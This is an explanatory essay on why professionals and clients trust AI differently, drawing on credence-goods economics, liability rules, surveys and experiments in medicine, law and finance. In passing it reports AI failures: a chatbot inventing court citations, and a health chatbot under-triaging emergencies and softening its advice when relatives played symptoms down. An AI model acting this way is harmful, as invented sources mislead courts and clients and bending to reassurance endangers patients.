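# Why doctors, lawyers and financial advisers trust AI differently from their clients

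## What professionals and clients each have at stake

Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers sell advice to people who know less about the subject than they do. Chatbots such as ChatGPT have given those people somewhere else to ask and the professionals a new tool. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to write by processing enormous amounts of text. A common claim is that professionals trust AI less than their clients do. Here, a professional is someone who holds a licence and answers personally, in law or before a regulator, for their advice. A client is anyone who receives the advice, including patients.

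The inequality between professionals and clients is much older than AI and begins with what a client buys.

### Advice as a credence good

Buyers can judge a coat before paying for it and a wine once they drink it, but some services stay hard to judge even after the buyer has used them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, named these credence goods and used repair work as their typical case. A driver whose car starts again knows that the repair was enough, but not whether all of it was needed.

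In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) attribute the problem to two conditions. Customers lack the expertise to know what service they need, and it costs less to have one supplier both diagnose the fault and fix it. The person who tells customers what they need therefore also profits from supplying it. Darby and Karni argue that even in a competitive market, sellers tend to prescribe more than the problem requires.

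Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, sort abuses by experts into undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging. A doctor who sends home a patient in need of surgery has undertreated him. A lawyer who sues where a letter would have settled the matter has overtreated the client, and one who bills for hours nobody worked has overcharged. Financial advice tends to fail a little differently, usually through a product that does not suit the buyer and often pays the adviser a good commission.

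Researchers have measured some of this by sending in buyers whose needs they already knew. In one Swiss study, a patient who needed no dental work visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. In a study of life insurance in India, agents recommended a suitable product as little as 5% of the time. *Credence goods in the literature*, a review by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), reports both results. It counts lawyers among the sellers of credence goods, but none of the field studies it gathers on the extent of fraud cover lawyers, so for law the case rests more on the structure of the service than on measurement.

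Ten years before Darby and Karni, the economist Kenneth Arrow explained how society responds to such a market in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). He noted that patients are buying information, and that a buyer who could judge its value would already have it. Patients also cannot learn from repeated purchases, as they do with groceries, because serious illness is rare. Ideally, insurance on results would let patients pay only for benefit, but no market offers it. Arrow argued that other institutions develop in its place, and that the special customs of the medical profession are largely such substitutes. Patients hand over much of the decision to doctors, who in return take on a duty to put the patient's welfare ahead of their own income, and this duty is part of what patients buy even though they cannot inspect it.

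Licensing works before anybody gives advice. It reduces buyers' uncertainty about quality by excluding people who have not met a set standard of training. The Oregon Medical Board, which has licensed doctors since 1889, describes its purpose as protecting the health and safety of the state's citizens. Arrow acknowledged that licensing restricts supply, raises the cost of care and reserves for doctors simple tasks that people with less training could do more cheaply. A state could instead certify qualified practitioners and leave buyers free to use others. He also acknowledged that a licence certifies a doctor's training but is little evidence of whether the doctor keeps up as medicine changes. He still thought that the public's wish for assured quality explained licensing better than the desire for monopoly income did. Arrow wrote about medicine, but he noted strong similarities in the market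 for legal services and thought all professions shared some of these features.

Liability makes the adviser pay after a bad result, and a simple game shows how much difference this can make. In the version used in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and solving it is worth 10 points. Only the seller can see which kind it is. A full treatment costs the seller 6 points and solves either kind, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small kind. A buyer who stays out of the market keeps 1.6 points.

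With no rules, a selfish seller always supplies the cheap treatment and bills for the full one. Buyers foresee this, so they expect to pay every time but collect 10 points only half the time. At a price of 3 they average 2 points, enough to make buying worthwhile, but at 4 they would average 1, which is too little. The price therefore settles at 3, and buyers with a big problem never get it solved. If sellers are obliged to solve the problem, the price rises to 5, each buyer gains 5 points for certain, and each seller still averages 1. The market as a whole then earns 24 points, up from 12.

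Real people follow the theory less closely, but liability matters to them too. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) ran a game of this kind with 936 participants. Theory predicted that the market would work well if sellers were liable, or if buyers could verify which treatment they had received. Liability had a large effect, but verification had a minor one at best. Letting sellers build a reputation changed little. Competition lowered prices, but sellers who were not liable still often gave buyers less treatment than they needed.

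Liability still matters when the seller is an AI. Erlei found that, without liability, people were less willing to approach an AI seller than a human one. Yet most of the people who played sellers chose to hand their decisions to an AI when the game let them. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) then used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyer and seller. When buyers and sellers met only once, the markets mostly broke down unless the sellers were liable or were instructed to care about everyone's welfare. The sellers in these games had no licence or career to lose, so we can learn little from them about how a practising doctor would choose. The games also make liability perfect, since the rules force the seller to solve the problem. Outside the laboratory, a client has to notice the bad advice and then prove it, and Erlei and Meub point out that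 proof is often impossible.

### Who can punish a bad adviser

A wrong answer harms the client first, through damaged health, lost savings or a lost case. How much it harms the professional depends on who can trace the error and punish it. The American arrangements illustrate this fairly well.

A patient can sue a doctor for malpractice. To win, the patient must show that the doctor fell short of the standard of care, meaning the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent practitioner, and that the lapse caused the injury. The state medical board can also restrict or revoke the doctor's licence. North Carolina's board, which oversees about 65,000 licence holders, opened 3,938 cases in 2025, more than in any earlier year. The largest group, 1,545, alleged substandard care unrelated to prescribing, according to the North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report*. An open case is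 only an allegation, but quality of care was also the leading cause of the board's adverse actions that year.

Lawyers answer to the judge as well as to their clients. A court can fine a lawyer for a false or careless filing while the case is still under way, even if the client hasn't complained. The bar authorities that license lawyers can suspend or disbar them. Clients can also sue for malpractice, though a client who lost in court generally has to prove that competent work would have won, which means re-arguing the original case. The malpractice insurer pays such claims and can then raise the lawyer's premium or decline to renew the policy.

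Financial advisory firms that charge for investment advice register with the Securities and Exchange Commission or with a state. Brokers, who buy and sell securities for customers, answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that supervises its member firms under federal law. FINRA barred 182 individuals and suspended 354 in 2024, according to its *Key Statistics*. Customers with complaints against brokers usually go to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a lawsuit. FINRA's *Dispute Resolution Services Statistics* report 1,394 new customer cases in the first nine months of 2026. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, complains that investors won fewer than 30% of final hearings in 2025. That figure excludes the roughly 69% of customer cases that settle, and the vast majority of settlements pay the customer something, according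 to FINRA's *Resolution and Results for Customers*.

All of these bodies act against people and firms that they license, insure or have before them in court. A client who acts on a chatbot's answer without consulting a professional may have some claim against the company that made the chatbot, but has no adviser they could report to a board.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

People use the word trust loosely, which causes problems when they apply it to AI. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* (Sagona, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as relying on others in the expectation that they will be competent and act in good faith, which combines a belief with an action. It also gives a narrower definition from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, in which trust is a person's estimate of how likely another party is to act helpfully, or at least do no harm. The narrower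 definition suits AI better, because a doctor who trusts software expects it to work consistently and has no motives to assess.

On this reading, trust in AI is the belief that its output will be good enough for the purpose. Reliance is acting on that output. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches how often the AI is right.

Suppose a patient and his doctor ask the same chatbot whether two drugs are safe together, and both think its answer is 90% likely to be right. The patient takes the pills, while the doctor checks a reference work before prescribing them. They trust the chatbot equally, but only the patient relies on it. Researchers who measured trust by asking how often each of them acts on AI advice would wrongly conclude that the doctor trusts it less. Her caution also doesn't show whether 90% was a sensible estimate. If the chatbot gets such questions right 70% of the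 time, both are overconfident by 20 points. Checking the reference work protects her patients, but it doesn't improve her calibration unless she keeps track of how often the chatbot is right.

A person's trust in a chatbot can match its average accuracy and still be wrong for particular kinds of question. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time about common drugs, which make up two-thirds of the questions, and 50% of the time about rare ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but someone who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right will trust it too little on common drugs and far too much on rare ones.

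The doctor's use of the chatbot in the example was supervised, because the doctor could review its answer and overrule it before anyone took a pill. The patient's use was unsupervised, because he acted on its answer with no professional in between. Sagona and colleagues observe that patients often don't deal with medical AI directly and must trust their doctors to use it wisely. This is true of software that reads scans in a hospital, but not of a chatbot that someone consults about symptoms on their phone. A survey question about "AI in medicine" may bring either situation to mind.

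Supervised use requires only that a professional can check the output, not that anyone does. Erlei mentions two court cases from 2023. In the British one, *Harber*, a taxpayer with no lawyer to catch the error supported her appeal to a tax tribunal with nine earlier decisions, all invented by an AI. In the American one, Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, used Google's chatbot Bard to find case citations and passed them to his own lawyer, who filed them without checking whether the cases existed, which they did not.

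### Four possible reasons for a gap

If professionals do trust AI less than clients, or rely on it less, one possible reason is knowledge, since people trained in a field can recognise wrong answers that a client would accept. Another is liability, because a professional who passes on an AI's mistake can be sued or lose their licence. A third is status protection, meaning resistance to AI that serves a profession's income, authority or exclusive right to give advice. The difference may instead come from clients' outside option, meaning what they would do without AI. A doctor without AI still has her training and her colleagues, while a patient without it may have to wait three weeks for an appointment.

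These explanations are compatible, and Sagona and colleagues name both liability and the fear of replacement among the reasons for doctors' wariness. A radiologist may have seen the software miss a tumour and may also worry about being sued. Her income may depend on reading scans, and she may have a colleague next door to ask instead. All four reasons would make her more cautious, so an observer could not tell from her caution alone how much each contributes.

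## Where professionals trust AI less than clients, and where they do not

Showing that professionals trust AI less than their clients do would require asking both groups the same question, which few researchers have done. Pollsters usually ask doctors about the tools they use at work and the public about AI in medicine generally, so the two groups have different things in mind when they answer.

The surveys better support a narrower claim, that professionals are most wary of clients using AI without them, while clients are most wary of AI that no professional checks. The medical evidence supports this fairly well, although many patients are uneasy even when their own doctor uses AI. There is less evidence in law and finance, and one set of experiments on legal advice suggests the opposite.

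### American doctors

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 76% of the 1,692 doctors who responded thought AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023. The doctors responded between 15 January and 2 February.

Doctors' use of AI has grown faster than their approval of it. The share who used at least one AI application in their practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 72% in 2026. (The association reports current use at over 80%, but that includes the 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered.) Most of this use is reading and paperwork. The most common task, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, and 28% used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes. Only 17% used it to help with a diagnosis. A doctor who sees an advantage in AI may therefore be thinking of a program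 that types up her notes, which takes much less trust than relying on AI to find a tumour.

Two in five doctors were as concerned about AI as they were excited by it, and 88% were at least mildly concerned about losing skills. Most wanted evidence that the tools are safe and effective, and 85% wanted to be consulted on, or responsible for, bringing AI into their practice.

Doctors' answers changed when the user was a patient. Most assumed that patients already take health questions to AI, thought this acceptable within limits, and saw general questions about health and medication as a good use for it. For tasks that call for clinical judgement, many preferred that patients avoid AI, and nearly half wanted patients never to use it to interpret radiology or pathology results. Yet diagnostic ability was one of the two areas where doctors expected AI to bring the greatest benefits. Since the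 same doctors gave both answers, differences between samples can't explain the contrast. The two cases differ in who uses the AI and whether a doctor is there to check it.

Someone can object to patients relying on AI and still have a high opinion of the software. In Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare*, a medical spokesman named Tripathi puts AI's error rate at only 2%, but still warns, "I would be really concerned about a patient who is following AI." His figure is rough, and real error rates vary a great deal with the task, but someone who believes AI is right 98% of the time trusts it quite a lot. He objects because a patient using it alone has nobody to catch the errors.

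### American patients

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults from late June 2026. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI in their own healthcare for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Judging by these figures and the doctors' 76%, patients trust AI far less than doctors do, which is the reverse of the usual claim.

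The two figures measure different things, though. The doctors judged whether AI helps them at work, and much of what they use it for is clerical. Pew's respondents said how they would feel about AI helping to diagnose them.

Pew also asked about eight tasks and let people choose between AI acting alone, AI with a final human review, and no AI. For translating between patients and staff, 52% accepted AI with a human review, 26% accepted it alone, and 12% wanted no AI. About half or more would let AI analyse scans and lab tests, or explain the results, if a human did the final review. Support was lower for letting AI decide a diagnosis or an insurance claim. Only 5% would let AI decide claims alone, and 46% wanted no AI involvement in them.

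Review by a professional clearly matters to patients, but it doesn't remove their unease. Pew's 60% were reacting to their own doctor using AI, which is about as close to supervised use as a survey question gets. In October 2026, Handler, Nair and colleagues reported in *Your doctor may already be using AI* that only one in four Americans were comfortable with their doctor using AI.

Gallup's poll, published in November, found that over half of American adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). More people were comfortable than in Pew's poll, even though Gallup asked about AI making decisions rather than assisting a doctor. The explicit right to override is the most likely reason. The two pollsters also used different samples,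 so the wording may not account for all of the difference between 30% and more than 50%.

*Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, from the University of Michigan's Institute for Healthcare Policy & Innovation, reports that many respondents were comfortable with AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker on its own. They accepted it more readily when it performed well, but they wanted human judgement as well.

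In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, Chai, Abraham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 110 men with prostate cancer in late 2025. All were on active surveillance, meaning that their doctors monitor the tumour with repeated tests and hold off treating it. On a ten-point scale, the men gave urologists a median trust rating of 8 and AI in healthcare a 6. The gap was narrower for reading scans and biopsies, where specialists scored 8 and AI trained for the job scored 7.

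Chai and colleagues then described a case in which a doctor had said that either treatment or further surveillance would be suitable, and an AI recommended one of them. Very few men dismissed the AI's advice, but none would have chosen treatment based on that advice alone, and only three would have chosen surveillance. Most would have considered the recommendation and then asked a doctor or done more research. So they were willing to use AI that they trusted only moderately, as long as they could check it.

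The men came from a patient newsletter and two patient organisations, and roughly one subscriber in twenty responded, so they are probably more engaged than most patients. The survey compares patients' trust in AI with their trust in doctors, not with doctors' trust in AI, so patients who trust AI less than they trust their urologists may still trust it more than their urologists do.

Patients and doctors both want control over the use of AI. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), a majority wanted more say over whether AI is used in their care, much like the doctors who wanted to be consulted before AI came into their practice. People were least insistent on being told about AI in scheduling, where 33% felt no need to know.

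People use AI less cautiously than their answers to pollsters suggest. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that a quarter of Americans have used AI for health information, although only 4% of those users strongly trust its accuracy.

### Gallup's clinicians were guessing about their patients

Journalists described the November Gallup poll in two incompatible ways. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, writes that it compared how comfortable patients and doctors are with AI, while Vaidya writes that patients are more open to AI than providers assume.

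Vaidya's version matches the underlying figure. Yesil (2026) explains in *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* that 36% of primary care clinicians believed their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, 20 points below the share of the public who were. The 36% therefore reflects clinicians' guesses about their patients, not their own comfort with AI. If 100 clinicians were all comfortable with AI but 64 expected their patients to dislike it, Gallup would still record 36%, and Thompson's headline would wrongly describe these clinicians as less comfortable than their patients.

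The clinicians' estimate of 36% is well below Gallup's own figure of about 56%, but slightly above Pew's 30% and the one in four that Handler and colleagues report. Clinicians may therefore have judged public opinion fairly well if they were picturing a patient who learns that AI helped with the diagnosis but is not told about a right to override it.

### A survey of endoscopists and patients

The World Endoscopy Organization came closer than most to asking both professionals and clients about AI. Endoscopists pass a camera into the gut to look for disease, including polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can now analyse the video as they work, highlight a possible polyp and suggest what type it is. *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy* (Ahmad, de Groof and colleagues, 2026) reports on questionnaires that 476 endoscopists and 1,237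 members of the public answered during 2023.

About 90% of the endoscopists agreed that AI would improve the quality of endoscopy, and about 85% that it would improve results for patients. More than 80% would probably use polyp-detecting software if they had it. Sixty-eight per cent would feel more comfortable leaving a small, harmless-looking polyp in place if AI supported the diagnosis. This is a fairly serious form of reliance, because a mistake could leave a dangerous growth behind. Even so, almost half expected the software to lengthen procedures, 41% thought it would lead to unnecessary removal of polyps, and 37% thought endoscopists would come to depend on it or lose skills.

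The patients were positive, but less so. Fifty-five per cent trusted AI in endoscopy, 15% did not, and the rest were neutral. Three-quarters supported its use to help analyse the images. Only 28% thought it could diagnose better than an experienced endoscopist, and 92% wanted the doctor to remain responsible for the decision.

Ahmad and colleagues never asked the endoscopists whether they trusted AI, so comparing the endoscopists' 90% with the patients' 55% doesn't show that patients trust it less. The two questionnaires overlapped on only two points, both about liability.

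Forty-seven per cent of the endoscopists surveyed worried about medical liability arising from AI errors, as did 51% of the patients. Samples of this size could easily produce a four-point difference by chance. The endoscopists, whom a court might hold liable, were no more worried than the patients, which counts against the idea that fear of lawsuits sets professionals apart.

The second was who should answer for an error when an endoscopist uses AI for support. Fifty-six per cent of endoscopists named the endoscopist, against 45% of patients. Patients were much more likely to name the hospital (32% against 8%). Even here the wording differed slightly, since patients were asked who should be "held liable" and endoscopists who should be "held responsible". A doctor may feel responsible for a patient's injury without thinking she should pay for it, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

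Both samples have problems. The endoscopists heard about the survey through the organisation's newsletter or emails from committee members, so those already interested in new technology were probably more likely to respond. The patients came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Only a quarter had ever been gastroenterology patients, and about half were 30 or younger. The patients read an introduction that described how AI finds more polyps but left out possible harms. Several of the researchers have worked as consultants or paid speakers for companies that make endoscopy equipment.

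The 2023 answers may also be out of date. Yam and colleagues found that the share of Americans under 30 who expect AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. A panel this young might well view AI less favorably today.

Other surveys have also covered both clinicians and patients, with mixed results. Gertz, a researcher interviewed by Healio (2023), reported that health professionals were more likely than other respondents to think AI would do more harm than good. This fits the familiar claim that professionals trust AI less than clients do, and it comes from one survey that asked both groups. But more than 80% of the professionals were not using AI at the time, and the questions were about hypothetical systems. Doctors have since adopted AI quickly, so their 2023 views are a poor guide to what they think of the tools they now use every week.

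In later surveys, professionals tend to trust AI more than patients do, or about as much. TechTarget reported that in a 2025 survey for Philips, which makes medical equipment, healthcare providers thought AI was promising while patients were unsure. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 74% of clinicians and 68% of patients worried that relying on AI would erode clinicians' skills. Wolters Kluwer also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells reference software to hospitals. In its *AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension*, patients were comfortable with AI for tasks other than diagnosis, with 73% accepting software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes, and 63% approving of clinicians using AI to answer their emails.

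Many patients have no settled view of AI in healthcare, so their answers are likely to vary with the wording of a question. When United States of Care (2025), a health policy organisation, asked people how they felt about it, 26% called themselves optimistic, 27% uncertain and 26% concerned.

### Lawyers and their clients

The best evidence that clients will accept AI with no professional behind it comes from legal advice. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 288 members of the public, using advice written by lawyers and by a large language model.

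In the first experiment, participants rated how willing they would be to act on advice written by a lawyer or the AI. Those who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the AI's advice, while those who knew it were about equally willing to act on either. The second experiment repeated the test without naming the source, and participants again favoured the AI's advice.

The third experiment tested whether people could tell the AI's advice from the lawyers'. They did slightly better than chance, averaging 0.59 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Participants in the first two experiments may therefore have had a faint idea of which advice came from a machine and preferred it anyway. Style is one possible explanation for the preference. The AI's answers were shorter and used more complex language than the lawyers'. Readers who can't judge the law may take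 complex language as a sign of competence, as one would expect from buyers of a credence good.

These results do not fit well with the idea that clients are most wary of AI nobody checks. Participants who knew that no lawyer had written the advice did not rate it lower. However, they were rating text in an imagined situation, with no house or court case of their own at risk. They also weren't offered the option most of the prostate patients chose, to consider the AI's advice and then ask a professional about it. Schneiders and colleagues did not ask practising lawyers for the same ratings, so the experiments cannot show whether lawyers would have been more cautious.

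Surveys of law firms' clients cover AI used under a lawyer's supervision. Clio, which sells software to law firms, reported in its 2024 *Legal Trends Report* that about seven in ten clients either preferred firms that use AI or had no preference. Combining the two groups makes clients sound more enthusiastic about AI than they are. Those with no preference may simply trust the lawyer to check the software's work.

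Thomson Reuters' *2025 Generative AI in Professional Services Report* found that a majority of corporate clients wanted their outside law firms to use generative AI, and that most did not know whether their firms were doing so. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools for legal research. Large companies also employ their own lawyers, who instruct outside firms, review the work and can catch some of its errors. These companies pay the bill if a junior lawyer spends ten hours on something software could draft in one. Their support for AI is therefore weak evidence of what an individual client, such as a tenant facing eviction, would want.

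### Financial advisers and their clients

In finance, contrary to the usual claim, professionals trust AI more than their clients do. Avaloq, which sells software to banks and wealth managers, reported in 2026 that wealth managers were positive about AI while their clients' trust in it was falling.

Avaloq's business depends on wealth managers buying technology, so reports of their enthusiasm for AI help its marketing. The fall in clients' trust helps the company less, which perhaps makes that finding a little more believable. But a fall doesn't show that clients now trust AI less than their advisers do. If clients' trust dropped from 70% to 60% while managers' trust stood at 50%, clients would still trust AI more. Managers can also be positive about AI without trusting it. A manager may like software that drafts his client letters and frees an afternoon a week, but still check every figure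 it produces.

The managers and clients are also probably judging different uses of AI. Wealth managers think about tools they control, whereas a client may picture a program choosing investments for a pension. Until a regulator or university asks both groups the same questions, the financial evidence is weaker than the medical evidence, and the argument shouldn't rely on it much.

### Why two separate surveys can mislead

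Two surveys can show a large gap between groups that agree completely if they ask different questions. When Pew asked about translation, 52% accepted AI with a human review and 26% accepted it alone, so 78% accepted it in some form. If doctors and patients both held exactly these views, 78% of doctors would accept AI translation that somebody reviews, and 26% of patients would accept AI translating by itself. A journalist who compared those two results would report a 52-point gap in trust, even though the groups hold the same views.

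American doctors also earn more and have more education than most of the public. Yam and colleagues found that 55% of upper-income Americans expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with 25% of lower-income Americans. If doctors turn out to be more optimistic than the average adult, income and education may explain much of the difference, so a fair test would compare them with patients of similar income.

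Measured trust also depends on the answer options. When Ahmad and colleagues asked the endoscopy patients whether they trusted the AI, 30% chose the neutral option, and excluding them raises the share who trusted it from 55% to 78%. Survey dates can also distort the results, because comparing a 2023 survey of doctors with a 2026 survey of patients would miss the years in which doctors' use of AI nearly doubled.

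The table below lists the main comparisons. Only two of them come from asking professionals and clients the same question about AI's merits or risks in general, and their results conflict.

| Comparison | Who appears to trust AI less | Did both groups answer the same question? |
|---|---|---|
| US doctors (American Medical Association, 2026) and US adults (Yam and colleagues, 2026) | Patients | No. Doctors judged whether AI helps them give care, and the public judged its own comfort with AI in diagnosis and treatment. |
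| US adults and primary care clinicians (Gallup, 2026, reported by Vaidya and Yesil) | Cannot tell | No. The public gave its own view, and clinicians guessed their patients' view. |
| Health professionals and other respondents (Healio, 2023) | Professionals | Yes, on whether AI would do more harm than good. |
| Endoscopists and patients on the value of AI (Ahmad and colleagues, 2023 data) | Patients | No. Endoscopists judged its benefits, and patients rated their trust. |
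| Endoscopists and patients on liability for AI errors (Ahmad and colleagues, 2023 data) | Neither | Yes, on whether they were worried about it. |
| Lawyers and the public (Schneiders and colleagues, 2025) | Cannot tell | No. Only the public rated the advice. |
| Law firms and their clients (Clio, 2024; Thomson Reuters, 2025) | Cannot tell | No. The figures cover clients' preferences about their lawyers' use of AI. |
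| Wealth managers and their clients (Avaloq, 2026) | Clients | No. The finding sets managers' general attitude against a trend in clients' trust. |

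## What professionals know about AI errors

American doctors mostly value AI in their own work, but many don't want patients to use it alone for questions that call for clinical judgement. Their medical knowledge could explain both attitudes. It lets them spot mistakes in an AI's answers, estimate from those mistakes roughly how often it goes wrong, and use that estimate to decide when to act on its answers. Patients reading the same answers find each of these steps harder.

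### What it is worth to catch an error

Suppose an AI gets 50 out of 1,000 questions wrong, an error rate of 5%. A professional who catches 80% of the errors acts on 10 wrong answers, an error rate of 1%. A client who catches 20% acts on 40, an error rate of 4%, even though the AI is equally accurate for both of them.

A professional can therefore think well of the AI and still have good reason to worry about clients who use it alone. She also benefits more from it than they do. Suppose each answer saves its user $20 of time and trouble, and each error acted on costs $600. The professional loses an average of $6 per answer to errors, which leaves her $14 ahead, or $9 if checking each answer takes $5 of her time. The client loses an average of $24 per answer, so he would do better without the AI.

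Whether an answer needs checking depends heavily on the stakes. If an error costs only $100, the client is $16 ahead on each answer and doesn't need anyone to check it. Many doctors in the American Medical Association's survey made a similar distinction between general health questions and interpreting scans.

The professional keeps her advantage only if she checks the AI's answers well. If she gets used to the AI being right and stops checking, she acts on all 50 errors and does worse than the client. She can also introduce errors by overruling correct answers. If she wrongly replaces just 4% of the 950 correct answers, she adds 38 errors to the 10 she missed. That makes 48 errors, barely fewer than the 50 she would make without checking.

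Two people can use the same AI and form different ideas of its accuracy. The client has noticed 10 errors in 1,000 answers and may conclude that the AI is wrong 1% of the time. The professional has noticed 40 and puts the rate at 4%, much closer to the true 5%. She also learns faster because she asks more questions. At 20 questions a week, she notices about 40 errors a year, while a client who asks ten questions a year would notice one error in a decade.

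Professionals can also overestimate how often AI goes wrong, because they hear about other people's serious mistakes with it. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a comparison of legal research tools, mentions over 370 reported cases worldwide of practitioners filing court papers in which AI had invented citations or got the law wrong. Some of those lawyers paid fines, and the cases made memorable news. But nobody reports the filings in which the AI was right, so lawyers can't tell from the news how often these errors happen.

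### How well clients spot wrong answers

The 20% in the example is invented, but members of the public did no better in one experiment. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public. Four doctors graded the AI's answers and put 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. The researchers then showed a mixture of doctors' answers and AI answers from both groups to 300 people recruited online, split across three experiments.

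In the first experiment, participants guessed who had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. In the second, they judged whether each answer was valid without knowing its source. They accepted 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers, 81% of the doctors' answers, and 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers, which graders had doubts about. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors' advice.

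The low-accuracy group included answers that the graders had mostly marked "maybe", so accepting one wasn't always a mistake. The participants were also imagining someone else's problem. Current models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3 did. But readers don't learn medicine just because models improve, and a reader who couldn't spot GPT-3's mistakes will probably struggle to spot rarer and subtler ones.

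Three of the doctors who graded answers in the study knew which ones came from the AI, and they rated those well below answers written by doctors for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other doctors rated the same material without knowing the source and found no significant difference. The first group's low ratings may therefore have come partly from knowing the source, not from errors they had spotted. This is only weak evidence, because there were just nine doctors and the two groups were made up of different people.

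Reading a finished answer is easier than getting one from a chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, one of them about a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

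When the researchers gave the models the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

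Accuracy fell at two points. In the conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because users left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then lost about half of the remaining accuracy because they often left the right condition out of their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions users wrote down. Users therefore chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

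Participants made mistakes mainly because they couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. They accepted some bad suggestions, but many also passed over the right answer when it was on their screens, which looks more like under-reliance than over-trust.

A doctor has an advantage before the AI answers, because she knows which symptoms to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the referral letter and the patient's history were enough for doctors to reach the diagnosis that was finally accepted. The example above gave the professional and the client the same 5% error rate, which is too low for a client who describes his symptoms badly.

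Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are several generations old. They expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but doubted that the gains would automatically reach real users. Newer evidence gives their doubt some support. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* also describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, which told more than half of the people with emergencies to see someone within 24 to 48 hours when they needed an emergency department. Experienced triage nurses know to give little weight to a relative's reassurance, but in borderline cases the odds that ChatGPT Health changed its advice were 11.7 times higher if friends or family played the symptoms down. The true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 37, but even the low end is worrying, because most of the changes were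 towards less urgent care.

These tests may exaggerate the problem. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that part of the failure comes from how researchers set up the test. A chatbot that has to pick from fixed options may do worse than one that can answer in its own words and ask questions. The figure of more than half is therefore a poor guide to how often ChatGPT Health would misdirect patients in practice.

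People also report less trust than these experiments might suggest. Raynes and Maese found that few Americans who use AI for health information strongly trust it. But knowing that a chatbot makes mistakes doesn't help much if you can't tell which answers are wrong.

### Experts who ignore good advice

In several experiments, experts relied on good advice less than its accuracy justified, so knowing more about AI's errors does not fully explain how much they trust it.

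*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies in which algorithms predicted human health and behaviour 10% better than human forecasters on average. Experts and lay people still often choose the human forecast. In the paper's experiments, people's preference for an algorithm weakened after they saw it make mistakes.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found something close to the opposite. Participants gave identical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The two results are more compatible than they appear, because Logg and colleagues' participants never saw their algorithm fail, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also preferred the algorithm or had no preference before they saw any results. Clients who have never noticed an AI error are in much the same position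 as Logg and colleagues' participants, while a professional who notices 40 a year is closer to Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who had seen the algorithm make mistakes.

It can be reasonable to lose trust after one mistake. Suppose a lawyer thinks a new research tool is equally likely to be a good one that errs 5% of the time or a poor one that errs 30% of the time. If its first answer is wrong, she should think it is six times as likely to be the poor one. If the next ten answers are correct, she should think there is about a 78% chance that it is the good one. She is irrationally averse to the tool if she still distrusts it after that, or if she forgives a colleague with a worse record.

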